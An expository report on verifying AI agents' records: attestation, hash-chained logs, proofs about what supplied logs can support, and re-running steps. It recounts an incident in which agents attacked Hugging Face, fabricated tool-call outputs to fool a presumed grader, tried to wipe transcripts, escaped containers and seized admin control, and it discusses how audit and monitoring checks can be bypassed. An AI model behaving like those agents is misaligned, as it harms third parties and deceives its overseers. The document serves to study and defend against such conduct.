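3. The hardware returns a signed statement that contains the measurement and commits to the random number and the program's public key. The signature traces back to the manufacturer.
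4. The guard verifies the signature and compares the measurement with a list of approved programs. From then on, it accepts only messages that match that public key.

In ElephantAgent, this took a median of 1.61 seconds, and the guard repeats it only occasionally, such as after a recovery.

Attackers can roll back software too, so the list of approved programs must be kept up to date. *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) describes an attacker who reinstalls an outdated program with a known flaw to get at the data it protected. Because the old program is authentic, attestation will identify it correctly, and the verifier will accept it unless it has been removed from the list.

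The protection also applies only while the program runs, as Chockler and Gotsman point out. Once the power is off, someone can replace the stored state with an older version, so trusted hardware still needs a counter or an outside service.

### A signed input can be false

Attestation identifies the code that ran but does not show that the code's input was true. An approved harness can read "tests passed" from the agent's folder and record it with a valid receipt, even if nobody ran the tests.

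*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (Suzuki, 2026) describes a system that is so strict elsewhere that this gap is easy to see. The agent is a tiny neural network with 416 weights, and it records its history on a test version of the Solana blockchain. Each step comes with a mathematical proof that the network computed its new state correctly from the previous state and the latest input. The blockchain stores the current step number and a fingerprint of the state, and it rejected an old proof that Suzuki replayed.

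In one version of the system, the inputs come from an oracle, which on blockchains means a party that supplies outside data, not a procedure that judges behavior. The oracle signs five numbers for each step. The proof shows that the signature is valid and that the network used those numbers. The blockchain then checks that the signing key is the registered one and that the signature belongs to the current step. The agent completed 168 steps this way without a rejection. When Suzuki submitted a proof with a different oracle's key, the blockchain rejected it.

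Suzuki states that none of this proves the input "truthful or benign". In these runs, the agent's operator also held the oracle's key. The program required the two keys to differ but could not require them to belong to different people. Replacing the single oracle with a committee would spread the trust, and the system could fine members who contradicted themselves. But if the members consistently signed the same false numbers, nothing on the blockchain would expose them.

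An auditor can narrow the gap by having attested code produce a fact instead of receiving it as input. If the approved program runs the tests itself, where the agent can't interfere, its signature covers how the result was produced. This would not work for a temperature reading or a customer's claim about her income, which must come from outside the computer.

### Manufacturer, firmware and physical access

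A verifier who accepts an attestation also trusts the hardware's manufacturer, whose keys are used to authenticate the signature, and its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Someone who stole a manufacturer's key could make a false attestation look genuine, and a flaw in the firmware could expose a protected program's secrets. ElephantAgent's proofs assume that nobody can read or change the protected memory while a program runs. Researchers have recently shown that attackers with physical access to a server can defeat some current forms of this memory protection.

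Mathematical proofs like Suzuki's don't rely on the hardware manufacturer, but the software that makes and checks the proofs must be correct. The people who ran a one-time setup must also have destroyed its secret values, since anyone who kept those values could forge proofs.

Physical access matters most when the company under audit owns the server. An attested machine in that company's building gives the insurer weaker evidence than one in an unrelated provider's data center, although the provider's staff then have physical access instead.

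The insurer can detect a rollback afterward without trusted hardware. The company can include the memory's latest step number and fingerprint in the messages it already sends every ten minutes. If the company later presents the step-4 memory as current, the insurer can point to the message for step 5. But this would not stop the agent from acting on the old permission in the meantime. Preventing that requires a check before each query.

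## The Hugging Face incident of July 2026: transcripts as evidence

The company and the insurer in the earlier examples are invented. In July 2026, agents at OpenAI attacked another company, and outside investigators had to reconstruct what happened mostly from records OpenAI gave them.

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specific flaw in a target program and retrieve a secret string, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. But they all installed software through a shared server called Artifactory, and on July 8 some of them started leaving messages there in the names of folders. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on this message board. About 700 of them joined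 an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and most or all of the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

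### What OpenAI supplied

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, and was on contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits in July and August. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also could not run the research model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

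Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked for the analysis and restricted it to July 7 to 13. Wijk and colleagues give June 26 as the official start, but nearly everything they read dates from July 7 or later. For the earlier days, they had one transcript and OpenAI's assurance that no critical step was missing.

| Evidence | How OpenAI selected or collected it | Known weaknesses |
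|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts | Keyword searches | Missing stretches of activity, no times for single actions, some false tool calls |
| The message board | A copy of one section of Artifactory, made on July 20 | No messages from other channels, possible changes by agents |
| OpenAI's statements | Written assurances and conversations with nine researchers | The investigators could not check all of them |

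OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way are a poor basis for estimating how common any behavior was. After the investigators pointed out that their data was incomplete, OpenAI searched for every run between July 7 and 13 that mentioned the message board's address. This search found 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had.

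Each transcript contains an agent's reasoning and its tool calls, with approximate times for the start and end of the run but none for the actions in between. OpenAI said that it could not reconstruct those times with the time and computing power available. The investigators therefore estimated them and checked their method against 20 tool calls for which OpenAI had retrieved the exact times. The estimates are probably good enough to order events hours apart, but they are less reliable over short intervals. In one case, a false tool call seemed to predate the message board, and the investigators suspect that the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or nobody had tampered with that call.

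OpenAI also attested that it had not redacted the transcripts, and the investigators noticed no sign that it had. Careful redaction would leave no sign, so this assurance rests mainly on OpenAI's word. The attestation is still some evidence, because a leak or a later inquiry could expose it if it were false.

OpenAI also had some control over the published report. It could remove non-public information, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. Commenters on the report's LessWrong post, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, disputed whether an investigation on these terms was independent. One replied that OpenAI had at least let the investigators come back twice for more data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent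 root cause investigations* reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

### Tracing messages back to transcripts

The investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by comparing them with the message board. They picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Most of the transcripts had gaps, however, so they estimated that they could see a bit over 90% of the board's activity. A sample of 100 leaves a margin of error of a few percentage points.

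Many of the gaps came from container resets, which returned an agent's machine and memory to an earlier state and deleted the latest part of its transcript. These resets resembled rollbacks, except that the infrastructure usually caused them by accident. Messages on the board survived a reset, so they could reveal activity missing from the transcript.

Some agents tried to clear their transcripts by causing resets. The investigators found no evidence that any had succeeded by July 13, but they acknowledge that a successful attempt could have erased its own traces. They base their confidence mostly on the board, where agents had reported a long series of failures.

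Comparing the transcripts with a sample of messages from the board would miss an agent that never posted there or that used another channel. The comparison is also a better safeguard against tampering by the agents than by OpenAI, because an agent would have needed different access to alter each record, while OpenAI supplied both. OpenAI could have hidden a run by withholding the transcript and deleting the matching messages. Nothing suggests that it did, and much of what it handed over was embarrassing.

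The agents may also have changed the board. OpenAI copied it on July 20, a day after agents had gained control of the cluster that Artifactory ran on. In the transcripts up to July 13, agents sometimes tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators never saw an attempt succeed. They had no transcripts from July 19. They consider a significant change unlikely, partly because the agents had little reason to make one.

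Anyone could post on the board under any name. After one agent accidentally impersonated another on July 13, several agents began signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of that day, at least 19 agents had posted public keys, and the board held 429 signed messages out of about 63,000 in all. The signatures could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not which agent held it. At least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators instead identified authors by finding the action that posted each message.

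### False tool calls

The agents had a reason to falsify their transcripts. Many of their tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Within hours, agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way.

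As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the calculated flags. A checker that reads the transcript as well as the results file is harder to fool, but it also gives agents a motive to falsify the transcript. In this incident, believing that such a checker existed was enough to make the agents try to deceive it.

At least 20% of the agents in the collection showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, or around half under looser criteria. Some agents found ways to make a transcript show a command that had not run, or output that a command had not produced. In one test, the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", with a different word as its output.

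At least 96 transcripts, a little over 7% of the collection, contain false tool calls. This figure counts transcripts rather than individual tool calls. Most transcripts are extremely long, and the investigators found only small tests within them. The figure also can't be applied to all of OpenAI's agents, because the collection covers only those that had some contact with the board, out of tens of thousands on the benchmark. Among the agents that had contact, the true share is probably higher, because the automated search missed some cases, including false tool calls by the agent that had started the board.

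The false tool calls in these transcripts were already false when they were recorded. Agents also wanted to delete evidence that they had seen a flag too early, which would have been an attack on the record's integrity. They often edited log files inside their own containers, but this did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, which a separate mechanism produced. The investigators found no case in which an agent changed an earlier entry in its real transcript. A hash chain would therefore have verified the false tool calls along with the true ones.

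All the false tool calls the investigators found were easy to spot, which is only partly reassuring because those are the ones a search would find. Wijk and colleagues argue that if agents had managed to tamper without leaving evidence, some less successful attempts of intermediate size should have turned up too, and none did. The argument is reasonable, though they admit they did not search the board thoroughly for reports of successful tampering of this kind.

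Two other things made the tampering visible. An agent first had to take preparatory steps, which the transcript recorded normally, so an auditor could often anticipate the tampering. The agents also described what they were doing in their reasoning, which the transcript included, and made little effort to disguise it. The investigators are not sure why, and an agent could in principle write misleading reasoning.

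### Did graders and monitors see altered logs?

OpenAI acknowledges that its models sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs and message logs. But it says no observed attempt to manipulate the record of tool calls "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". An online critic of the investigations calls this claim false, citing the transcripts with false tool calls.

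The investigators' report gives the critic considerable support. Wijk and colleagues write that agents used their technique "to alter outputs in our actual transcripts", and they distinguish these transcripts from the log files that agents could edit without effect. OpenAI's statement is wrong if its graders or monitors read the same transcripts.

Neither report establishes that they did. The grader for this benchmark apparently did not read transcripts. The monitors are harder to judge, because OpenAI researchers told the investigators that they were running monitoring systems over transcripts from the incident to look for severe deception. This suggests that some monitors read the same material, but they may have used a different copy or had additional logs.

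OpenAI may also have meant something narrower by "affected", namely that no agent changed a log entry after the system wrote it. Both accounts could then be correct, because the logs would have accurately preserved false information. But few readers would take the sentence that way, and it would be misleading without an explanation.

The investigators did not rule on the question. Redwood Research's edition of the joint report explains that they did not see OpenAI's report before publication and that checking its claims was outside their remit. The dispute is still open, but OpenAI could probably settle it by identifying the logs its graders and monitors read and showing what those logs contain for the 96 transcripts.

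The critic also argues that nobody could now verify whether the displayed commands ran, which may be too pessimistic. OpenAI retrieved exact times for 20 tool calls, so it must have had some record beyond the transcripts the investigators received. It is unknown whether that record shows what ran or only contains the same false entries.

### What the records could still support

Despite these weaknesses, the investigators reconstructed the attack in detail. They identified the agent that found working Hugging Face credentials at about 9:40 on the morning of July 10. The same agent found a way to read files from a Hugging Face server early the next day, and another agent ran code there that afternoon. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon joined in.

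Evidence beyond OpenAI's transcripts supports the central facts. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files that the agents had stored with an outside service. By the time OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials in response to a break-in on its own systems. Its own investigation had also found the same outside account and the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server. Neither the agents nor OpenAI wrote Hugging Face's records, so this agreement is strong evidence that the attack came from OpenAI's systems, though it is little help in determining what the agents were trying to achieve.

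METR wrote in October 2026 that recent incidents had left a lot of evidence and that current AI systems are bad at concealment. The Hugging Face incident fits that description, though an incident that agents had concealed well would be missing from the known cases. Agents that are bad at concealment may also still be able to alter records. In a preprint from September 2026, most of the agents tested could alter their own traces.

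Motives are harder to establish than actions. The security firm Asymmetric Security could not establish intent in its report of October 1, 2026. Wijk and colleagues had the agents' written reasoning, and an automated analysis of 100 agents that joined the attack classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. But the investigators had no time to check these classifications closely.

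The investigators relied on automated analysis throughout because many of the transcripts run to millions of tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model processes. They used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits, mostly to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents under investigation. When reading the transcripts, it overlooked data, invented differences between two sets of them, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, its summary did not make clear that an agent had disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code as a harmless one.

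The investigators found no specific case in which GPT-5.6 Sol lied, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. An unnoticed lie is less of a concern for the main events, which they could check directly against the messages and transcripts. It is more of a concern for negative findings, such as the absence of subtle tampering, because those depend on GPT-5.6 Sol having looked carefully and reported honestly.

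### Three proposed repairs

The critic measures OpenAI's records against the reference monitor, the tamper-proof mechanism that Anderson described in 1972, and proposes three repairs.

The first safeguard, aimed at the false tool calls, is to run the program that executes tool calls where the agent can't reach it, and have it sign a record of each call with a key the agent doesn't have. This would work only if the program stayed out of reach even when an agent escaped from its container. Some agents did escape and replaced part of the system that handled their tool calls, so they could have reached any key stored there. A signer on another machine would have kept its key, but it could have recorded only the command it sent and the reply it received, so it would have signed a false reply if the agent's machine had sent one.

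The signer can close the gap only by running the command itself or observing it from somewhere the agent cannot interfere. OpenAI reports that agents gained full administrative control inside their virtual machine on July 9, so the kernel monitor that Pirch and colleagues used would not have been enough if it had run there.

The second repair is to keep hash-chained, forward-secure and timestamped records that survive a reset. With timestamps, the investigators would not have had to estimate when each action happened, and records that survived resets would have filled many of the gaps in the transcripts. Forward-secure keys would have let them check that no agent had edited earlier entries, instead of inferring it from a search that found no such edits. Keeping the same kind of records for changes to the message board would also have reduced the doubt about July 19.

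None of this would have confirmed that OpenAI had redacted nothing, because OpenAI would have held the starting keys. To allow that check, OpenAI would have had to anchor the transcripts with an outsider while the agents were still running. Even then, the investigators would have needed another way to find out whether OpenAI's keyword searches had missed relevant runs.

The third repair is to require remote attestation for anything that receives a model's weights (the numbers that define the model) or credentials, so that there is proof of the conditions under which each session started. The investigators relied largely on OpenAI to tell them which model and settings each run had used, and attestation could have confirmed those details. It probably would not have detected the tampering, because the agents changed the system after it had started. But it would have shown that each run began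 on unmodified software, which forward-secure logs depend on.

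## Proofs of what a log supplied by the audited party can support

The Hugging Face investigators saw no sign that OpenAI had redacted its transcripts, but they could not have ruled out redaction from the transcripts alone. Several papers from 2026 prove limits of this kind and show which claims an auditor can settle from a supplied log and what the auditor must assume to settle others.

### Making a claim checkable

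Zhao calls a claim about an agent auditable when it specifies four things: the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our agent is safe" specifies none of these. "The agent never read the payroll file" is better, but it still needs work:

| Part of the claim | Entry |
|---|---|
| Policy | File access policy, version 3: the agent may not open the payroll file |
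| Actions and period | Every file the agent opened from March 1 to 31 |
| Records and their writers | The agent's log, written by the harness, and the access log of the file server, which another team runs |
| Rule | One of the three verdicts below |

The verdicts are:

- **Contradicted**, if the records establish that the agent broke the policy.
- **Supported**, if the records show that they captured every relevant action and that each one followed the policy.
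- **Undecidable** in all other cases. The auditor then names the record that is missing.

### Two histories with the same log

The proof assumes that the audited party, meaning the agent and the team that runs it, may leave actions out of its log but never logs an action that did not happen. It also assumes that independent writers, such as the file server, accurately record whatever passes through them, and that the audited party cannot change their records. A rule is sound if it never returns "supported" for a false claim or "contradicted" for a true one.

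Here are two possible histories of the same month:

| | Files the agent opened | Files in the agent's log |
|---|---|---|
| History 1 | Budget, minutes, staff list | Budget, minutes, staff list |
| History 2 | Budget, minutes, payroll, staff list | Budget, minutes, staff list |

The agent's log contains the same three lines in both histories, so a rule that reads only that log must return the same verdict for both. "Supported" would be wrong in history 2 and "contradicted" would be wrong in history 1, so a sound rule must return "undecidable".

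In the earlier results file, the agent wrote a false line. Here the audited party can mislead an auditor by leaving out a single line, even though every line in the log is true.

Soundness allows no errors. Auditors normally accept some risk of error, and Zhao leaves aside the sampling methods and thresholds they use to manage it. An auditor with good reason to think that the harness rarely omits anything could still conclude that the agent probably never read the file, but that reason has to come from outside the log.

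### Why refuting is easier than supporting

In Zhao's teaching case, a firm requires a person to approve every outgoing attachment through an authorization server. On March 6, the firm's agent emails a document to a press address after someone confirms the email in the agent's chat window. The mail gateway logs the delivery, and the agent's own log shows that it sent the email. The server's complete list of permissions contains none for this email. This disproves the claim that every email had a permission, even if most of the month's other records are missing.

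The refutation still needs one complete record, the list of permissions. For another email in the same case, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour. The verdict on that email is "undecidable" because a permission may have existed.

Supporting the claim is harder because the auditor needs independent records that would look different if the agent had sent even one email without permission. Zhao proves that if someone could always add a violation to the history without changing the independent records, no sound rule can return "supported". A related result shows that if only the agent recorded that a person approved an action, no sound rule can return "supported" for a policy that requires approval.

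The payroll policy is a flat ban, so the auditor needs no list of permissions to refute the claim. The verdict depends on what the file server's log shows:

| File server's log | Other facts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One read of the payroll file | Only the agent can use the account | Contradicted |
| One read of the payroll file | The agent shares the account with employees | Undecidable |
| No read | The log is complete, and there is no other way to reach the file | Supported |
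| No read | The agent can also open a backup copy on another machine | Undecidable |

The company could also support the claim by showing that the agent could not have read the file. For instance, the file might have been encrypted all month with a key that never reached any machine the agent could use.

The assumption that the audited party never invents actions is generous, since agents in the Hugging Face incident produced false tool calls. Without it, more histories fit the log, so claims that the log failed to support remain unsupported. Some refutations also become weaker. In the email case, the gateway proves that someone sent the document, but the evidence that the agent sent it comes from the agent's own log. Zhao has not tested the method on real audits.

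One genuine record can support a claim that something happened, such as "the agent ran the tests", but refuting the claim takes a complete log. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) applies this to messages between agents. The sending agent attaches records from a log kept by a separate signing service, and the receiving agent checks them. In a benchmark with 712 false messages, the receiver accepted ten. All ten cited a test run that had passed, but the code had since changed and the tests now failed. The method cannot prove that something never happened, because the sender chooses which records to attach.

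### Withheld records

A company that supplies its own log can also withhold parts of it. *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?* (Han, 2026) shows how missing records affect verdicts about teams of agents.

In one of Han's test runs, a team had to choose between two answers, BETA and DELTA. Two independent reports, each with a weight of two, supported BETA. Two copies of one news story, each with a weight of three, supported DELTA. The team's rule was to count copies only once, but the step that admits reports counted both, which put DELTA ahead by six to four. The team still answered BETA because the agent that combined the reports detected the duplication and corrected it. The public transcript would have looked the same if the admission step had worked, so a reader could find the error only in that step's own log.

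Han's method considers every run that could have produced the available records. If all of those runs break the rule, the records establish a violation. If none of them does, the records rule one out. Otherwise, the verdict is "unknown". Removing records can only increase the number of runs that fit the rest, so it can change a verdict to "unknown" but never reverse it.

This means a company cannot turn a refuted claim into a supported one by withholding records, though it can make the claim undecidable. An auditor who lets undecidable claims pass therefore rewards companies for withholding evidence. The result holds only if the auditor stops treating a shortened log as complete. If someone deletes the record of the agent reading the payroll file from the file server's log, and the auditor still believes the log is complete, the auditor will wrongly conclude that the agent never read the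 file.

Language models that act as auditors may need explicit instructions about what each verdict requires. In Han's tests, a model with a general prompt often claimed certainty that the records did not justify. Prompts that spelled out the requirements largely prevented this.

### Seals on a supplied log

If the harness leaves the payroll read out of the agent's log, sealing and anchoring the log will not reveal the omission. Zhao states as a corollary that signatures, hash chains and outside checkpoints on the audited party's entries cannot justify a finding of "supported" if the independent records would look the same with or without a violation. Consistent with this, *Hearsay* reports a test in which a hash chain over the harness's own log flagged none of 28 falsified records.

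Numbering the entries helps only if someone else assigns the numbers. A harness that omits the payroll read can number the other three entries 1, 2 and 3. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for recording what groups of agents do, leaves the numbering to components that the agents do not control. These components number every event on each channel they observe, such as tool calls or messages between agents, so an omitted event leaves a visible gap, but an action on a channel they do not observe leaves none.

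### The forgery game in Proof of Execution

In *Proof of Execution*, Rhodes and Kang (2026) ask what must go wrong for a false record to pass every check. Their design has four main parts. A planner, usually a language model, proposes actions. A gateway allows or denies each one and signs its decision. An effector carries out the allowed actions and is the only part with the credentials to change anything. A recorder signs the events and links them with hashes. A contract states what the agent may do and for how long.

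After a run, a program called the validator accepts the record only if:

1. the run began with a signed approval under a contract that was in force
2. an earlier signed approval covers every action that had an effect
3. no effect followed a denial
4. the signatures, hash links and order of events are correct
5. the inputs saved for replaying the run match the hashes in the record

Rhodes and Kang then define a game between an attacker and a challenger:

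1. The challenger creates secret signing keys for the gateway and the recorder.
2. The attacker may send both of them as many requests as it can afford to compute.
3. The attacker submits a contract, a record and the saved inputs, along with evidence of what really happened.
4. The attacker wins if the validator accepts the record although the real events broke one of the system's guarantees, for example because an action had no approval.

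They prove that the attacker's chance of winning is at most

*p*<sub>crypto</sub> + *ε*<sub>tc</sub> + *ε*<sub>dep</sub> + *ε*<sub>clock</sub>

Here *p*<sub>crypto</sub> stands for the terms that cover forged signatures and hash collisions. The other three terms are the probabilities that the trace is incomplete, that a step used an undeclared input, and that the recorder's clock ran backward.

The proof considers each kind of violation that the validator could miss. If the agent changed a file without approval and the validator accepted the record, then either the approval in the record carries a forged signature, two different pieces of data have the same hash, or the change is missing from the record. The proof traces every other kind of violation to one of these three failures and adds up the probabilities.

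With sound cryptography, *p*<sub>crypto</sub> is close to zero, so the strength of the guarantee depends on the other terms. Rhodes and Kang give no values for them. If a company's trace were incomplete in 2% of runs, its inputs undeclared in 1% and its clock wrong in 0.1%, the bound would be 3.1%, and longer keys would not lower it.

### Which assumptions an agent could break

The result rests on seven assumptions:

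| Assumption | What it requires | How an agent might break it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure signatures | Nobody can sign without the key | Not feasible |
| Secure hashes | Nobody can find two inputs with the same hash | Not feasible |
| Sound gateway | One gateway makes every decision, and its key is safe | Steal the key or take over the machine |
| Sound recorder | The recorder's key is safe, and its numbering only goes up | Steal the key or take over the machine |
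| Complete trace | The recorder seals an event before each lasting change or outside effect | Make the change with other credentials |
| Declared inputs | Each step lists everything it depends on | Use information that the step does not list |
| Steady clock | The recorder's time never runs backward | Reset the clock after taking over the machine |

The trace's completeness is probably the easiest property to break, because an agent can do it without attacking the gateway or the recorder. Rhodes and Kang prove that the trace will be complete if no credentials except the effector's can make changes and the effector waits for the recorder's receipt before each change. An overlooked password with write access breaks the first condition. This is a realistic threat, since agents in the Hugging Face incident found working credentials for another company's systems.

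The bound contains no term for a compromised gateway or recorder, so it offers an insurer little if the company runs both components itself.

The complete-trace assumption covers lasting changes and outside effects, but reading a file may be neither. If so, a record could pass all five checks without mentioning that the agent read the payroll file.

The assumptions also cover omissions better than fabrications, because they require an event for every effect but not the reverse. None of the seven clearly rules out a faulty effector that reports "tests passed" after a failed run.

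In tests of a prototype, the validator rejected every altered record and every recorded action that lacked an approval, with 10,000 trials for each type of attack. It accepted every genuine record. Rhodes and Kang acknowledge that these results follow from how the checks work. The tests also don't cover the payroll problem, because the unapproved actions were still in the record for the validator to find.

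### Grading the audit by its weakest part

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, grade the independence of a whole audit. They give it three scores from 0 to 3:

| Score | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | What the evidence withstands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | The same model, tools and hosting | Nothing |
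| 1 | Another team in the same organization | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but not the model version | Tampering by the agent |
| 2 | An outside firm that the audited company pays | At most a cloud provider | Later changes by the company or its providers |
| 3 | An outside party with enforceable access, such as a regulator | No learned components | Fabrication before anyone commits to the record |

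The grade is the lowest of the three scores because someone who wants an undeserved good opinion needs only one weak point. They could capture the auditor, exploit a blind spot that the auditor's model shares with the agent, or alter the evidence.

A log that the developer keeps out of the agent's reach scores 1 for evidence. An audit based on that log gets a grade of at most 1, even if a regulator appoints the auditor and the auditor's tools have nothing in common with the agent. If the agent can overwrite the log, the grade falls to 0. The investigation of the Hugging Face incident could get at most 1 for its work on OpenAI's transcripts, because OpenAI supplied them and no one else held fingerprints of them.

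Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate what each type of audit would detect under their model. A regulator's auditor with the developer's log, scored (3, 3, 1), would catch 85.9% of cases in which malicious text makes an agent suppress a warning, but none of the cases in which an operator rewrites the log. An internal team with independent tools and the best evidence, scored (1, 3, 3), would catch at least 51.6% of every type of fault in the model. Both audits have a grade of 1, so a reader should ask for all three scores. The percentages are calculated from values the researchers chose and are not measured detection rates.

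The evidence score also measures integrity, not completeness. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company that hashes public web pages. For 74 addresses, the company's program stopped reading at exactly its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Each hash was correct for the bytes read, but those bytes may have been only part of the page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want every important record to state what it covers and what it leaves out. A perfectly protected log of the agent's file tool could score 3 and still have no record of files that the agent opened through a shell.

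### A gateway that no action can bypass

Zhao's results give conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for supporting a claim. An auditor also needs something else, such as a gateway that every relevant action must pass through. Rhodes and Kang make much the same assumption when they give the effector the only working credentials.

Designers can easily specify such a gateway, but they can't guarantee it for every installation. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), a proposed set of rules for high-risk agent actions, requires a valid permission for each action that reaches its checkpoint. Some installations may leave other routes to the same effect, and the proposal does not claim that agents cannot bypass the checkpoint. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) compared what several controls checked with what the operating system's kernel observed, and found that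 many actions took effect unchecked.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes its system's records as "complete by construction". The system records every decision about an action, but an action that takes effect without such a decision would have no record.

For the payroll file, the auditor would have to rule out backup copies, email attachments, temporary files and disks that the agent's machine can read directly. Another agent might open the file and pass on the salaries, which would make the claim true but misleading. The auditor can check each of these routes, but it is hard to be sure the list is complete.

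The company can make the auditor's job easier by making a narrower claim. For example, the file server's log can support the claim that in March the server did not send the payroll file to any account the agent could use, if the log is complete and outside the control of the agent and its team. The insurer would then have to judge separately how likely it is that the agent saw the salaries some other way.

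## Re-running steps and random audits

Many runs leave no outside record like the file server's log. The auditor then has only the audited party's log, and Zhao proved that such a log cannot support a clean verdict by itself. The auditor can still repeat some of the work and compare the results, or check a random sample of runs to try to deter violations in the rest.

### Repeating a step

Re-running is simple for a deterministic program, one that always produces the same output from the same input. If an agent's log contains "0 tests failed", the auditor can run the same tests on the saved code. If any fail, the log was wrong. The auditor also needs the original software versions, since an updated library could change the outcome. A matching result shows that the code passes its tests, but not that the agent ran them.

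Language models usually choose each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model always takes the most likely word. Even at zero, commercial models do not repeat their outputs exactly, as *Pramāṇa* (Kadaboina, 2026) explains. Computers round decimals, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. The order can depend on which other requests the provider is processing. One changed digit can change which of two almost equally likely words the model chooses, and all the text after that may differ. Providers also update their models without notice.

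Kadaboina's proposed format for agents' claims separates checks that give the same verdict every time, such as comparing a reported lab value with the stored record, from checks that rely on a language model's judgment. An auditor can repeat the second kind but may get a different verdict.

### Comparing answers by distance

Alimoğlu (2026), in *Threshold Choice, Not Sample Size, Bounds Trustless Verification*, presents a method that tolerates this variation. The recorder, here the machine that ran the step, makes a claim that anyone can challenge:

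1. The recorder hashes the step's input, its output and anything else the step depended on, such as a website's reply.
2. It also hashes a policy, which says how to measure the distance between two outputs and sets a threshold, the largest distance that counts as agreement.
3. It deposits the hashes on a public blockchain, so it cannot change its claim later.
4. A challenger obtains the files, checks them against the hashes, and runs the step *k* times on the same input.
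5. The challenger measures the distance from the claimed output to each new output, and accepts the claim if the median distance is within the threshold.

The method measures distance by using a small language model to turn each text into a list of numbers. Texts on the same subject get similar lists. The method assumes that the recorder chose the policy before seeing the output. A recorder that chose it afterward could pick a convenient threshold, and the blockchain would not reveal this.

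In the main test, Claude Sonnet 5 answered questions from HotpotQA, a public question set. Alimoğlu used 15 questions to choose a threshold of 0.608 and another 15 to test it. The threshold accepted 44 of 45 pairs of honest answers to the same question and rejected 104 of 105 pairs of answers to different questions. But answers to different questions are easy to tell apart, and a competent liar would instead give a false answer to the same question.

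When the recorder gave a confident false answer, it passed in 26 of 29 trials with one re-run and in 27 of 29 with five. The false answers were typically 0.24 from the re-runs, far below the threshold. Extra re-runs measure that distance more precisely but do not increase it. One false answer reversed the order and dates of two Civil War battles but was only 0.115 from a correct answer, because both texts were about the same battles.

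A single threshold has to be loose enough for the most variable step. Honest answers were typically 0.088 apart, so a threshold of 0.608 allowed about seven times the usual variation. Alimoğlu therefore tried setting a separate threshold for each step, equal to the average distance between its re-runs plus one standard deviation. If five re-runs are 0.10 apart on average, with a standard deviation of 0.04, the threshold is 0.14, and a false answer at a distance of 0.24 fails.

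The table shows how often each rule gave the correct verdict, which was to accept the honest claims and reject the others.

| Recorder's claim | Fixed threshold, 1 re-run | Fixed threshold, 5 re-runs | Adaptive threshold, 5 re-runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Answer to an unrelated question | 14 of 14 | 14 of 14 | 13 of 14 |
| False answer to the right question | 3 of 29 | 2 of 29 | 19 of 29 |
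| False answer aimed at the fixed threshold | 3 of 15 | 2 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| False answer aimed at the adaptive threshold | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

The adaptive threshold did better partly because it is stricter. To allow for this, Alimoğlu also looked for the best fixed threshold that still accepted every honest claim. That threshold caught 9 of the 29 false answers in the third row, while the adaptive threshold caught 19, so the choice of threshold mattered much more than the number of re-runs.

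The adaptive threshold wrongly rejected 3 of 15 honest claims with three re-runs and none with five. Zero rejections in a sample of 15 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 20%. Alimoğlu applied the adaptive rule to saved results and has not deployed it.

These rates determine how much an auditor learns when a claim passes the check. If a claim is equally likely to be honest or a false answer to the right question, passing the fixed threshold with five re-runs raises the odds that it is honest to only about 1.07 to 1, while passing the adaptive threshold raises them to about 2.9 to 1. Neither rule can catch a false answer that stays within the normal variation between honest answers.

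### What re-running leaves out

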